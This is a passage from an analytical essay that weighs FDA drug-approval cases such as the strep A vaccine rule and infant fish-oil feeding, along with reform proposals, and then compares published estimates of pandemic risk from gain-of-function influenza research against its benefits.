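Readers also sent him the story of John Nestor, an FDA official who approved no new drugs between 1968 and 1972. The agency moved Nestor to a job with nothing to do, then reinstated him with an apology after he protested. Critics like to cite the reinstatement, but the superiors who moved him had recognized that a reviewer can be too cautious.

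### The strep A vaccine

Group A streptococcus, or strep A, is the bacterium that causes strep throat and scarlet fever. Untreated infections can lead to rheumatic fever, which can permanently damage the heart. *The FDA Could Clear The Path For A Strep A Vaccine* (Morrison, 2026) reports that strep A causes roughly 500,000 deaths a year, most of them in poorer countries. There is still no vaccine, and the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok blames the FDA, which he says shut down vaccine research for thirty years because of one uncontrolled study of 21 people.

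Amsen's *How to Build a Strep A Vaccine* recounts a small but alarming study in which Benedict Massell's team at Harvard injected 21 healthy children with a protein from the strep A bacterium between 1965 and 1967. Two of them definitely developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did. Among 447 unvaccinated children there were five cases, a rate that would predict about a quarter of a case among 21. Massell stopped the trial and urged extreme caution. In the 1970s a Chicago team gave adult volunteers smaller doses of a purer preparation, then deliberately infected them. In one of these trials only one of 19 vaccinated people fell ill, against nine in a control group of similar size. The volunteers who received the vaccine as a spray showed no sign of rheumatic heart disease.

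In 1979 the FDA nevertheless issued a rule against strep A products. According to the agency's own account, *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), an expert panel had been reviewing old bacterial mixtures sold for colds, asthma and arthritis, whose makers had no clinical data showing they were safe or effective. The panel said it was not condemning the purified vaccines then under study, but researchers and funders read the rule as a ban on all strep A vaccines. Developers complained at a workshop in 2004, and the FDA revoked the rule with effect from 2006, conceding that people had "perceived" it to cover vaccines it was never meant for.

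So Tabarrok's version is too simple. The FDA left a misleading rule in force for 27 years, but it did not set out to stop this research. That may illustrate unequal blame better than a deliberate ban would have. An official who clarified the rule would have risked blame if another vaccinated child fell ill, and nobody got into trouble for leaving it alone. It is not known whether anyone at the agency reasoned this way. They may not have realised how widely people had misread the rule.

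Nobody knows how many people died as a result. If there was a one in ten chance that the rule delayed a vaccine by ten years, and the vaccine would have prevented a fifth of the deaths, the expected loss is 100,000 lives. These inputs are guesses, and there were other obstacles. In the early 1990s biologists discovered that the protein comes in many variants. They now know of more than 275, and immunity to one does not reliably protect against the others. Strep A research gets about $14 million a year, while research on HIV/AIDS, which does similar damage to health, gets $1.5 billion. Twenty years after the rule ended, no candidate vaccine has reached phase 3, the last and largest stage of trials. A new strep A fund described by Global Health NOW (2026) hopes to have at least one ready for that stage by 2031.

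Morrison runs 1Day Sooner, a group that represents trial volunteers, and thinks the old rule still does harm. Developers are under pressure to add heart scans that other vaccines don't need, and manufacturers hesitate to pay for them. But given what happened to Massell's patients, some extra checking seems reasonable.

### Fish oil for infants

Some newborns cannot digest food, so doctors feed them through a vein. The standard American fluid got its fat from soybean oil, and babies who depended on it often developed liver disease. A European fluid called Omegaven used fish oil instead.

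Alexander used this case as his main example of what the FDA does when nobody is watching. The economist Alex Tabarrok reposted the original version in Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict*. In that version, the approved fluid lacked fish oil that babies need to develop. Researchers had worked this out by the early 2000s, but the FDA made it illegal to add the oil. Around 2010 a Boston hospital found a loophole, so parents who wanted their baby to live had to keep the child there. Approval in 2018 ended, in Alexander's words, "twenty years of easily preventable state-mandated deaths". Alexander called this typical of everything the agency does.

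The blogger Kevin Drum thought the story sounded wrong, and on Jabberwocking he compared it with an award speech by Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did most to bring Omegaven to the United States. In 2002 the FDA gave Gura emergency permission to import the fluid for one patient. In 2004 her hospital gave it to a baby with liver disease, who recovered. The FDA then suggested that she apply for regular permission to study it, and granted that too. The manufacturer did not want to sell Omegaven in America, and applied for approval only in 2012, after Gura had campaigned against the company in the press. The FDA agreed to accept comparisons with earlier patients instead of a new randomised trial, and approved the fluid six years after the application. In her speech Gura criticised funders, journals, other doctors and the manufacturer, but described the FDA as helpful.

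By the time Drum published, Alexander had read the same speech and written Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*. He admitted that he had taken the story from "the anti-FDA blogosphere" and checked only its outline. He had described the fluid as an additive that helped infant development, but it was a replacement that helped with liver disease. He had also failed to mention how few studies supported it. He now thought the FDA "comes out looking pretty good". In a later reply to Drum on the same blog, he withdrew the word "loophole" and cut the twenty years to between five and ten.

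Alexander stood by his charge that babies died while a better treatment existed, and that fourteen years passed between the first baby's recovery and approval. He blames the demanding approval process, which costs so much that the maker of a cheap product for a rare condition saw no point in applying. To explain how helpful staff can run a harmful system, he imagines a board that must approve every news story, in a process that takes ten years and costs $100 million. A reporter who discovers lead in a city's water might be grateful to the kind employees who guide her through the forms, but children would keep drinking the water while she waited for approval.

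Other evidence damages both accounts. Babies could get the fluid outside Boston. A hospital in San Antonio enrolled more than 50 babies in a study from 2011, according to UT Health San Antonio's *Fish oil could save preemie lives*, and Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) describes a similar project at Texas Children's Hospital. The official label, reproduced in RxLess' *Omegaven Drug Information*, limits the product to children who already have liver disease and warns that nobody has shown that the product prevents the disease. This weakens Drum's case for crediting the FDA with steering the application towards prevention, as well as Alexander's complaint that doctors could import the fluid only once a baby's liver had begun to fail.

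Omegaven probably works. gutsandgrowth (2021), a medical blog, summarises a study in which the liver condition cleared up in 65% of 189 children on fish oil and in 16% of 73 on soybean oil. Most of the soybean group were treated in earlier years, so later improvements in general care may explain part of the difference.

The case is poor evidence of unequal blame, because officials kept granting Gura's requests. It does support a different complaint, that getting permission is too burdensome. But the FDA was only part of the problem, since most doctors did not believe Gura's results and would not have rushed to use the fluid even if it had been legal. The case also shows how a story can become fixed in people's minds as they repeat it. Yudkowsky had made Omegaven a central example in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book about why institutions fail, and Alexander had been hearing the story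 for so long that he thought he could recite it from memory.

### What the critics would change

Alexander introduces his preferred reform with the example of a drug he thinks the FDA should not have endorsed. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease against the advice of its own experts. The drug removes plaques from the brain, but its trials had not convincingly shown that it slows patients' decline. It cost about $50,000 a year, and Alexander believed that approval would more or less oblige public and private insurers to pay for it.

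He therefore wants to separate three things that approval now combines: permission for doctors to prescribe a drug, an obligation on insurers to cover it, and the FDA's promise that it works. The agency could award one to five stars. Two stars might mean that a drug is almost certainly safe but may do nothing, and leading specialists could prescribe it. Ordinary doctors could prescribe a drug once it had three stars, companies could advertise it at four, and insurers would have to cover it only at five. Officials could then allow a doubtful drug without staking their reputation on it, which would weaken their incentive to delay.

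Maxwell Tabarrok wants to return to the law before 1962. Companies would still have to pass basic safety tests and prove what their drugs contain, but the FDA's review of whether a drug works would no longer be binding. A drug that skipped this review would carry a large red warning label. He notes that about a fifth of American prescriptions are already "off-label", meaning that doctors prescribe an approved drug for a condition the FDA never assessed it for. But those drugs have passed safety review, so off-label use is a weaker precedent for a drug that nobody has properly tested for any condition. Tabarrok has sometimes described his plan as leaving the FDA with power only over labels, which would also end its control of safety, but he says he wants to change only the efficacy rules.

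Morrison's proposals are narrower. He would let the first small trials in humans begin once an ethics committee and the host institution approve, with only a notice to the regulator. Australia has done this for about thirty years without clear evidence of more harm. He would also have the FDA presume that a drug is acceptable if Europe, Britain, Japan, Canada or Australia has approved it, unless the FDA can give a reason to object. Congress could add such changes in 2027, when it must renew the law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies, which pay for about half of its review budget.

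Few of these critics want to abolish regulation. Alexander would push the agency to be as lenient as possible, but when asked whether he would abolish it, he says he would first give it many chances to reform. Some of Tabarrok's readers would also scrap safety review and rely on patients' lawsuits instead, but Tabarrok does not propose that.

### What the trials are for

Defenders of the FDA have a good answer to these criticisms. A trial produces knowledge that every doctor and rival company can use, so no single firm would pay for enough of it voluntarily. Making approval depend on trials forces companies to find out whether their drugs work, and many don't. One of Alexander's readers counted ten earlier drugs that targeted the same brain plaques as aducanumab and failed in trials, even though some of them removed the plaques as intended. Without trials, doctors might have prescribed several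 of these drugs for years because the theory behind them was plausible.

Alexander partly concedes the point. He discusses a pill that combines an antidepressant with a cough medicine, both already on the market. Any doctor could prescribe the two together, but most, including Alexander, were waiting for better evidence. He writes that nobody will gather that evidence without a financial incentive, which FDA approval currently provides.

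Early access can also make a drug harder to test. Researchers in Hong Kong tried to run a randomised trial of the fish-oil fluid, but parents worked out what was happening and demanded it for their own babies. The Boston doctors would not run a larger trial because they thought it unethical to leave some babies on soybean oil. Trials would run into such problems far more often if every promising drug were on sale from the start.

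Tabarrok replies that the FDA's requirements are the worst way to fund knowledge about drugs, because they make all drug development more expensive. He compares them to requiring years of expensive tests before anyone may switch on a machine that removes carbon from the air. He suggests that governments could pay for trials directly, perhaps by doubling NIH's budget, and reward companies whose drugs do well in them. Insurers, doctors and patients could still insist on FDA approval if they valued it.

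This would work if public money replaced what companies now spend. The fish-oil case gives some reason for doubt, since Gura's team wrote almost twenty grant proposals and outside funders rejected them all. If the requirement were removed before the money was secured, doctors could have more drugs but less evidence for choosing among them. Alexander's star system carries less of this risk, because companies would still need good trials to reach the ranks that allow advertising and guarantee payment.

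### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The agency has recently moved some way towards its critics. Besides its draft guidance on single-study approvals, it announced a new framework in October 2026 for reviewing rare disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). The health department also has a plan to speed up American drug research, called Operation Trialblazer, though Bilodeau (2026) is headlined *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*.

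Other changes have worked against speed. The FDA lost so many staff in 2025 that it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in 2026, and the acting head who took over in May retreated from policies that Makary had announced in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). The agency also shelved a disputed voucher programme for faster reviews. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, and some analysts expect no permanent head before the president's term ends (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

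Unequal blame can't explain delays of this kind. When the law forbids a sale until the FDA has reviewed the drug, losing reviewers can make patients wait longer even if the standard for approval falls. Companies also have less reason to invest in response to a lenient policy that the next commissioner may reverse, much as uncertainty about the 1979 rule kept funders away from strep A. A critic who wants faster approval should therefore want either a well-staffed agency or a law that lets more drugs go ahead without its permission, rather than a smaller agency under the same law.

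### The structure of the harm

Most of the people at risk from the drugs the FDA regulates have chosen to take them. An ordinary side effect does not spread from one patient to the next, so the number of people who take the drug limits the damage. Doctors can often detect the harm. In 2026, for example, the FDA warned of a rare eye condition linked to GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, as RAPS's *This Week*, a regulatory newsletter, noted. Once people know about the harm, the maker can withdraw the drug or doctors can stop prescribing it, so the number of victims stops growing.

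A typical drug therefore easily passes the ruin version of the tail-risk principle. It also passes the external-harm version if patients understand the risk, so a regulator would only have to police false claims and contaminated pills. The external-harm version particularly supports Alexander's plan to separate permission from insurance coverage. He quotes one estimate that aducanumab could have cost more than $100 billion a year if about 30% of America's six million Alzheimer's patients took it, and taxpayers who never agreed to buy it would have paid most of that.

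The expected-value version of the argument can't settle whether drug approval is too strict in general. A drug's harm can be bounded, voluntary and reversible and still exceed its benefit, as may happen with a weak drug for a mild disease. To show that the FDA is too strict, and not just that its mistakes are survivable, critics need figures on harm and benefit for each kind of disease.

Some drugs don't fit the pattern. Thalidomide, which pregnant women took for nausea, caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, none of whom had consented. Babies on intravenous feeding can't consent, so their parents must decide for them. Each use of an antibiotic helps resistant bacteria spread to people who never took it. A vaccine given to almost every healthy child exposes far more people to its risks than a cancer drug does, although it also protects people who don't take it. A drug that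 slightly raises the rate of a common illness, such as heart disease, may go undetected for years. Of these harms, only antibiotic resistance can keep spreading after people stop taking the drug.

Delaying a medical product can also harm bystanders, which strengthens the critics' case. According to Alexander, American laboratories had working coronavirus tests early in 2020 that the FDA would not let them use. By 1 March the United States had carried out 459 tests and South Korea 65,000. Infected people who could not get a test went out and passed the virus on. Under the external-harm version, the delay of those tests is more objectionable than the delay of almost any pill, because the people who caught the virus had not agreed to the risk.

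## How large the risk from gain-of-function research is

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people. A virus that spread this way among people could reach almost anyone. The case for restricting such work depends on how likely a virus is to escape and how many people it would then kill.

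### The H5N1 papers

In the early 2000s, H5N1 killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Scientists feared that it might evolve to spread easily while remaining as deadly. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, two research teams created viruses that did not exist in nature to find genetic signs of that change, so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses.

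The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the teams to hold back publication while it considered whether the details could help someone build a weapon. Its chair, Paul Keim, said he could not think of another pathogen "as scary as this one". Fouchier described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby quoted both remarks in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), part of a later dispute with Fouchier.

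In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both papers came out in 2012.

By then the results looked somewhat less frightening. Fouchier had told a scientific meeting that his virus spread less readily between ferrets than seasonal flu does, and that none of the six ferrets that caught it through the air had died. But with so few animals, the true death rate in ferrets could still be as high as 46%, Lipsitch and Inglesby calculate, and nobody knows how the virus would behave in people.

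### From an accident to a pandemic

For an accident to become a pandemic, someone must catch the virus in the laboratory and carry it outside, and the infection must then spread faster than health officials can contain it. The number of deaths depends on how many people catch the virus and what share of them it kills. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put numbers on this chain soon after the US government paused funding for some of the research. Their calculation amounts to

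expected deaths per laboratory-year = *i* × *s* × *D*

where *i* is the chance that a worker is infected during the year, *s* is the chance that the infection escapes control and spreads worldwide, and *D* is the number of people the pandemic would kill.

For *i*, they used American records of accidents with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most tightly. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, had four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of roughly 0.2% a year. The true rate is probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels. For *s*, they took a range of 5% to 60% from simple models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year.

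Past influenza pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population. The new virus might kill 1% of the people it infected if it had become much milder, or 60% if it stayed as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be. These inputs give between about 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby give 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the 2 million looks like a mistake, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is 200 expected deaths, and they report 2,000. Their final estimate is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from the fatality rate, which nobody can know in advance.

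A second set of accident records gives higher estimates. Level 3 laboratories at one NIH institute had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. On that basis, each full-time worker would account for between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered these figures as an illustration and gave reasons why they might be too high or too low. Laboratories that do this work often have better protection than ordinary biosafety level 3 laboratories, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But some countries have looser safety standards than the United States. The figures also leave out theft and the misuse of published results, which Lipsitch and Inglesby thought unlikely but wanted risk assessors to include.

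### Fouchier's estimate

A month later, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that historical averages don't account for the precautions in his laboratory. He worked through the same chain and reduced the estimate at each step.

None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier starts from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years, a total that counts everyone with access to the laboratories. His staff handle the virus only through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, and they work with animals in pairs. He assumes that these and other measures make infection at least ten times less likely. Vaccination prevents about 65% of the remaining infections, and antiviral drugs taken immediately after an accident prevent about 80% of the rest. With ten people allowed into the laboratory, he expects less than one infection in a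 million years.

He then lowers his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. Vaccines and drugs should cut the amount of virus the worker sheds by a factor of 100. Quarantine would leave the worker in contact with at most one other person instead of about 100, which cuts the chance by another factor of 100. He halves the result because the virus has adapted to ferrets, not people. He expects an infection to spread beyond the worker "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

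| Estimate | Chance of infection or escape per laboratory-year | Chance that it then spreads | Chance of both per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | less than 1 in 1 million | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 | less than 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier's estimate of the chance that a lab worker is infected is about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and his estimate of the chance that the infection then spreads is about 20,000 times lower. Together these differences produce the 40-million-fold gap between the estimates. He also thinks a pandemic would kill far fewer people than they suppose, partly because doctors rarely record mild cases of H5N1, but he gives no figure. So they disagree most about what happens after a worker is infected.

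Much of the gap comes from three round numbers, the factor of 10 for safer equipment and the two factors of 100 for reduced spread. Without them, the gap would shrink from a factor of 40 million to a factor of about 400. Fouchier admits nobody has measured how much the equipment helps, and he calls his factor of 10 conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby call it arbitrary, and they think vaccines and drugs together would make an infected person only five to eight times less infectious, even if both worked well against the altered virus.

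The factor for quarantine is the hardest to defend, because quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated an escape, including the contacts of laboratory workers and the isolation of their households, and found a 5–15% chance that nobody would detect it. If even 5% of infections go unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the overall chance of spread by at most a factor of 20, however strictly the hospital enforces it.

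The absence of viral infections from the American records is also weaker evidence than Fouchier suggests. By a standard statistical rule, if no events occur in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.15% a year, not much below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. They add that workers in other countries have caught viruses in high-containment laboratories. Many of the workers in the data behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the figure to account for these protections counts their benefit twice.

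Some accidents also bypass the precautions. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless or did not know that a dangerous flu virus had contaminated it. Even the best safety cabinets in Rotterdam would not protect someone who opened such material in another building.

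Fouchier is probably right that his laboratory was much safer than average. But his estimate of one event in 33 billion years is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, as Toby Ord and his co-authors argued about very small probabilities in general. Even someone who sees only a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly flawed could have good reason to worry. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures apply in that case, the expected loss is at least 1% of theirs, or 20 to 14,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

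### Other estimates

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimate the risk for a whole field of research. They also start from a 0.2% chance of escape per laboratory-year. If ten laboratories worked for ten years at that rate, the chance of at least one escape would be 18%. If an escape had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, the whole programme would have about a 2% chance of causing one.

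Their headline figure is much higher. They warn that such a programme could have up to a 27% chance of causing a pandemic, and they want the work banned for now. This worst case assumes a 30% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic and a 2.4% yearly escape rate, which they derive from an early official assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. But the Kansas figure was for foot-and-mouth disease reaching livestock, which can happen without any worker falling ill, so it is a poor guide to how often people catch influenza in a laboratory. The government later cut its estimate for the Kansas site by a factor of more than 600, from about 70% over 50 years to 0.11%, and a National Research Council committee criticised the new figure as far too optimistic.

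Estimates of the chance of spread agree more closely, except for Fouchier's. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, compares Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5–60% with 5–15% from Merler's simulation and 1–30% from his own study of infections that begin on crowded public transport, and chooses 10% as a middle value. Klotz (2019) calculates either 109 or 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year, depending on the fatality rate. The smaller figure is well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for expected deaths.

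In the newest model, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, one of whom was infected with a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, 42% of simulations led to an outbreak of at least 50 people within 100 days. Testing the workers once a week lowered this to 20–30%, depending on test accuracy and how quickly infected people isolated. Testing five times a week lowered it to 12–19%.

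In the simulation, even testing staff five times a week reduced the risk of an outbreak of 50 people by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.5. Such an outbreak is not a pandemic, and the simulated virus was not influenza, but the result makes Fouchier's factor of 100 for quarantine look optimistic for accidents that nobody notices. High-security laboratories do not usually test staff who feel well, so regular testing might be a cheap way to reduce the risk without stopping any research.

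Cohen and colleagues did not estimate how often workers become infected. They cite an earlier calculation of the overall danger by Klotz, who counted 14 laboratories working on bird flu modified to spread through the air among mammals. He estimated that, over five years, these laboratories together had about a 16% chance of a release into the community and about a 2.5% chance of causing a pandemic. The pandemic estimate is equivalent to about 1 in 2,800 per laboratory-year, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. But this is weak confirmation, because Klotz's method is much like theirs.

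### The Gryphon study

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned its own 1,001-page assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016) summarised the results for the government's advisers in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. Even with the most contagious influenza viruses, only a small minority of accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Most of the altered viruses in the study would be less dangerous overall than the natural strain behind the 1918 pandemic, but the worst could pose a greater pandemic risk than any strain yet found in nature.

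These findings compare altered viruses with natural ones and don't give the chance of a pandemic in a given year. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that NIH had asked its consultants for an absolute figure, but the data did not exist. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Human error accounted for most of the risk. The consultants estimated, for example, that staff were about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one set of data on human error in biological laboratories, so they borrowed error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

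Gryphon looked for real infections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016) points out that Gryphon found no reports of any over 20 years from about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza. Infections may be very rare, but it may also be that workers who caught the flu in the laboratory thought they had caught it at home, or that nobody reported the infections.

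Fouchier (2015), replying to Klotz, objected that many arguments against gain-of-function research apply equally to natural pathogens. If the 1918 virus is more dangerous than most altered strains, a consistent rule based on the size of the possible disaster should cover work on that virus too. Critics can answer that people already live with natural pathogens, whereas an experiment can create a new danger. But that answer is weak for the 1918 strain, because it no longer circulates.

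### The accident record

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents in which people or animals were exposed to dangerous pathogens. Laboratory accidents are the most common kind, but the list also includes biological attacks and accidents in weapons programmes, so dividing the total by the number of laboratories would not give an accident rate.

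Most of the accidents infected only one or two workers, and some infected nobody, but a few infected people outside the laboratory. In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above and apparently never entered the laboratory. In 2004, a year after the international SARS outbreak, two researchers at a Beijing institute caught the disease. The virus spread to several people outside the institute, and one researcher's mother died.

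The 1977 influenza, which infected millions of people, is the closest case to a laboratory-made pandemic. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, but they can't say whether the source was a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release. Fouchier replies that nobody can conclude the virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory, and that laboratories in 1977 had far weaker protection. The episode shows that people can start a worldwide outbreak by mistake or on purpose, but it is weak evidence of how often a modern laboratory would do so.

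Manheim and Lewis call their list of 71 events a generous underestimate. Accidents can go unreported because workers fear blame, institutions fear losing money, and governments have secrets to protect. An earlier search of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. Many others became public only because campaigners used freedom-of-information laws to obtain records from American universities, which may be why most of the known accidents happened in the United States.

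*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 (80%) led to cases in the community, and 29 caused deaths. Accidents that make outsiders ill are much more likely to be recorded, so the 80% figure cannot be applied to laboratory accidents in general.

Canadian law requires laboratories to report minor accidents, so Canada's records give a better idea of how many the lists miss. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, found 928 reports between 2016 and 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. Few involved anything like a pandemic virus. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* lists three confirmed infections that year, two of them with common causes of food poisoning, and no exposures to pathogens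 in the highest risk group. So serious infections are rare even where laboratories must report them, although mistakes are frequent.

### COVID-19

The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Many of the first known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, which suggests that the virus passed to people from wildlife, as the first SARS virus did, but nobody has identified the animal that infected them. A worker at the Wuhan Institute of Virology could also have caught the virus and carried it into the city, but no public record shows that the institute had the virus before the outbreak. A laboratory accident would not by itself implicate gain-of-function research, since the worker could have caught a natural virus from a sample. The case for restriction does not depend on the answer, because Lipsitch, Inglesby, Klotz and Sylvester based their estimates on older accidents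 and published them five years before the pandemic. Proof of a laboratory origin would greatly strengthen their case by showing that an accident can kill millions of people. If the virus proved to have a natural origin, the accident records would be unchanged, but research into natural threats would look more valuable.

### The benefits

According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters say gain-of-function research helps scientists understand how viruses evolve, which helps them design vaccines and drugs and recognise dangerous strains early. Lipsitch and Inglesby write that CDC experts sent teams to Cambodia after finding genetic markers there that had been identified in the H5N1 ferret experiments. Fouchier adds that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so even a modest improvement in preparation could save many lives.

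Critics doubt that the markers predict much. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, so a change that makes one strain dangerous may do nothing in another. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a marker that experts watched for, and officials who relied on it might have dismissed the strain as less dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that nobody has identified a pandemic influenza strain before it began to spread among people. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments, so governments did not need the results to take the threat seriously.

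Fouchier's defence makes this problem worse. He argues that his viruses may be harmless to people because they have adapted to ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the less the ferret results apply to people, the less useful they are for predicting human pandemics. If only a quarter of the altered viruses were dangerous to people, the estimated risk would fall by three quarters, but officials who used the results to choose which wild strains to target would be wrong three times out of four. This argument is slightly overstated, because a warning that is right one time in four could still be valuable if only one wild strain in a thousand is dangerous. But officials would need to know how often the warnings are right, and there is no tested method for finding out.

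The benefits look stronger for coronaviruses. Casagrande reports that some gain-of-function methods were essential for developing laboratory animals that show the human disease, which scientists need to test treatments. Such methods also help check that weakened live vaccines stay safe. For other questions, researchers could use alternatives, including computer models and virus parts that cannot infect anyone. A blanket ban would therefore give up some benefits that safer methods can't provide, even if a narrower ban on creating viruses that spread more easily would give up far fewer.

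These experiments should be compared with whatever else scientists could do with the same money. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) draw on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for research on human subjects that followed the trials of Nazi doctors, to argue that research that endangers lives should go ahead only if its benefits outweigh its risks and nobody can get the same benefits more safely. *Why Do Exceptionally Dangerous Gain-of-Function Experiments in Influenza?* argues that hardly any of these influenza experiments meet this standard. Some questions do require them, but those questions are narrow, and safer work had already produced findings similar to nearly all the ones that supporters cite.

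Supporters of gain-of-function research can object that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will matter. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that safer projects competing for the same funding could also produce surprises, so the hope of unexpected discoveries favours neither side. This is a good reply when funders must choose between projects, but it is weaker if a ban causes money and skilled people to leave the field.

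GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease. But even after more than a decade of argument, there was no broad agreement about how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments, including those for COVID-19. The auditors reviewed only a small body of literature, much of it commentary, and interviewed eight experts. Still, supporters had good reason to point to a vaccine that clearly depended on this work, and they do not seem to have persuaded the rest of the field that one exists.

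### Whether expected value settles the matter

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the lives that gain-of-function research on influenza could save by preventing natural pandemics. If a natural influenza pandemic kills 10 million people every 30 years, the average is about 333,000 deaths a year. If ten laboratories do this research and their work prevents all of those deaths, it saves about 33,000 lives per laboratory-year. The risk would be too high if the research caused more expected deaths than that. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate of 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year is about 40 times this limit.

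With lower estimates, the verdict depends on how much the research helps beyond what safer methods could achieve.

| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Share of natural pandemic deaths the research must prevent |
|---|---|
| 109 (Klotz, lower figure) | 0.3% |
| 2,000 (Lipsitch and Inglesby, lower figure) | 6% |
| 8,700 (Klotz, higher figure) | 26% |
| 33,000 | 100% |

It is hard to believe that these experiments prevent a quarter of all deaths from influenza pandemics when experts cannot agree that the experiments have directly produced a vaccine. So if the research causes 8,700 or more expected deaths, expected value counts clearly against it. Expected value clearly favours the research if Fouchier's figures are right, because even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would then add less than a tenth of an expected death per laboratory-year.

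An estimate between roughly 100 and a few thousand expected deaths doesn't settle whether the research is justified. Reasonable people could believe that better surveillance would prevent 0.3% or even 6% of pandemic deaths, or that the experiments add nothing to safer methods. The limits also depend on the assumptions. If each natural pandemic killed 100 million people, the research could justify ten times as much risk.

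This middle range is awkward for critics of the FDA, who can't consistently ignore the deaths a ban might cause. If they accept the figure of 109 deaths and think the research prevents 1% of pandemic deaths, they should allow it on expected-value grounds. To oppose it anyway, they would have to give extra weight to catastrophes, since the figure averages many years with no deaths and a rare year with millions.

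## What effective altruists and rationalists want done about dangerous pathogens

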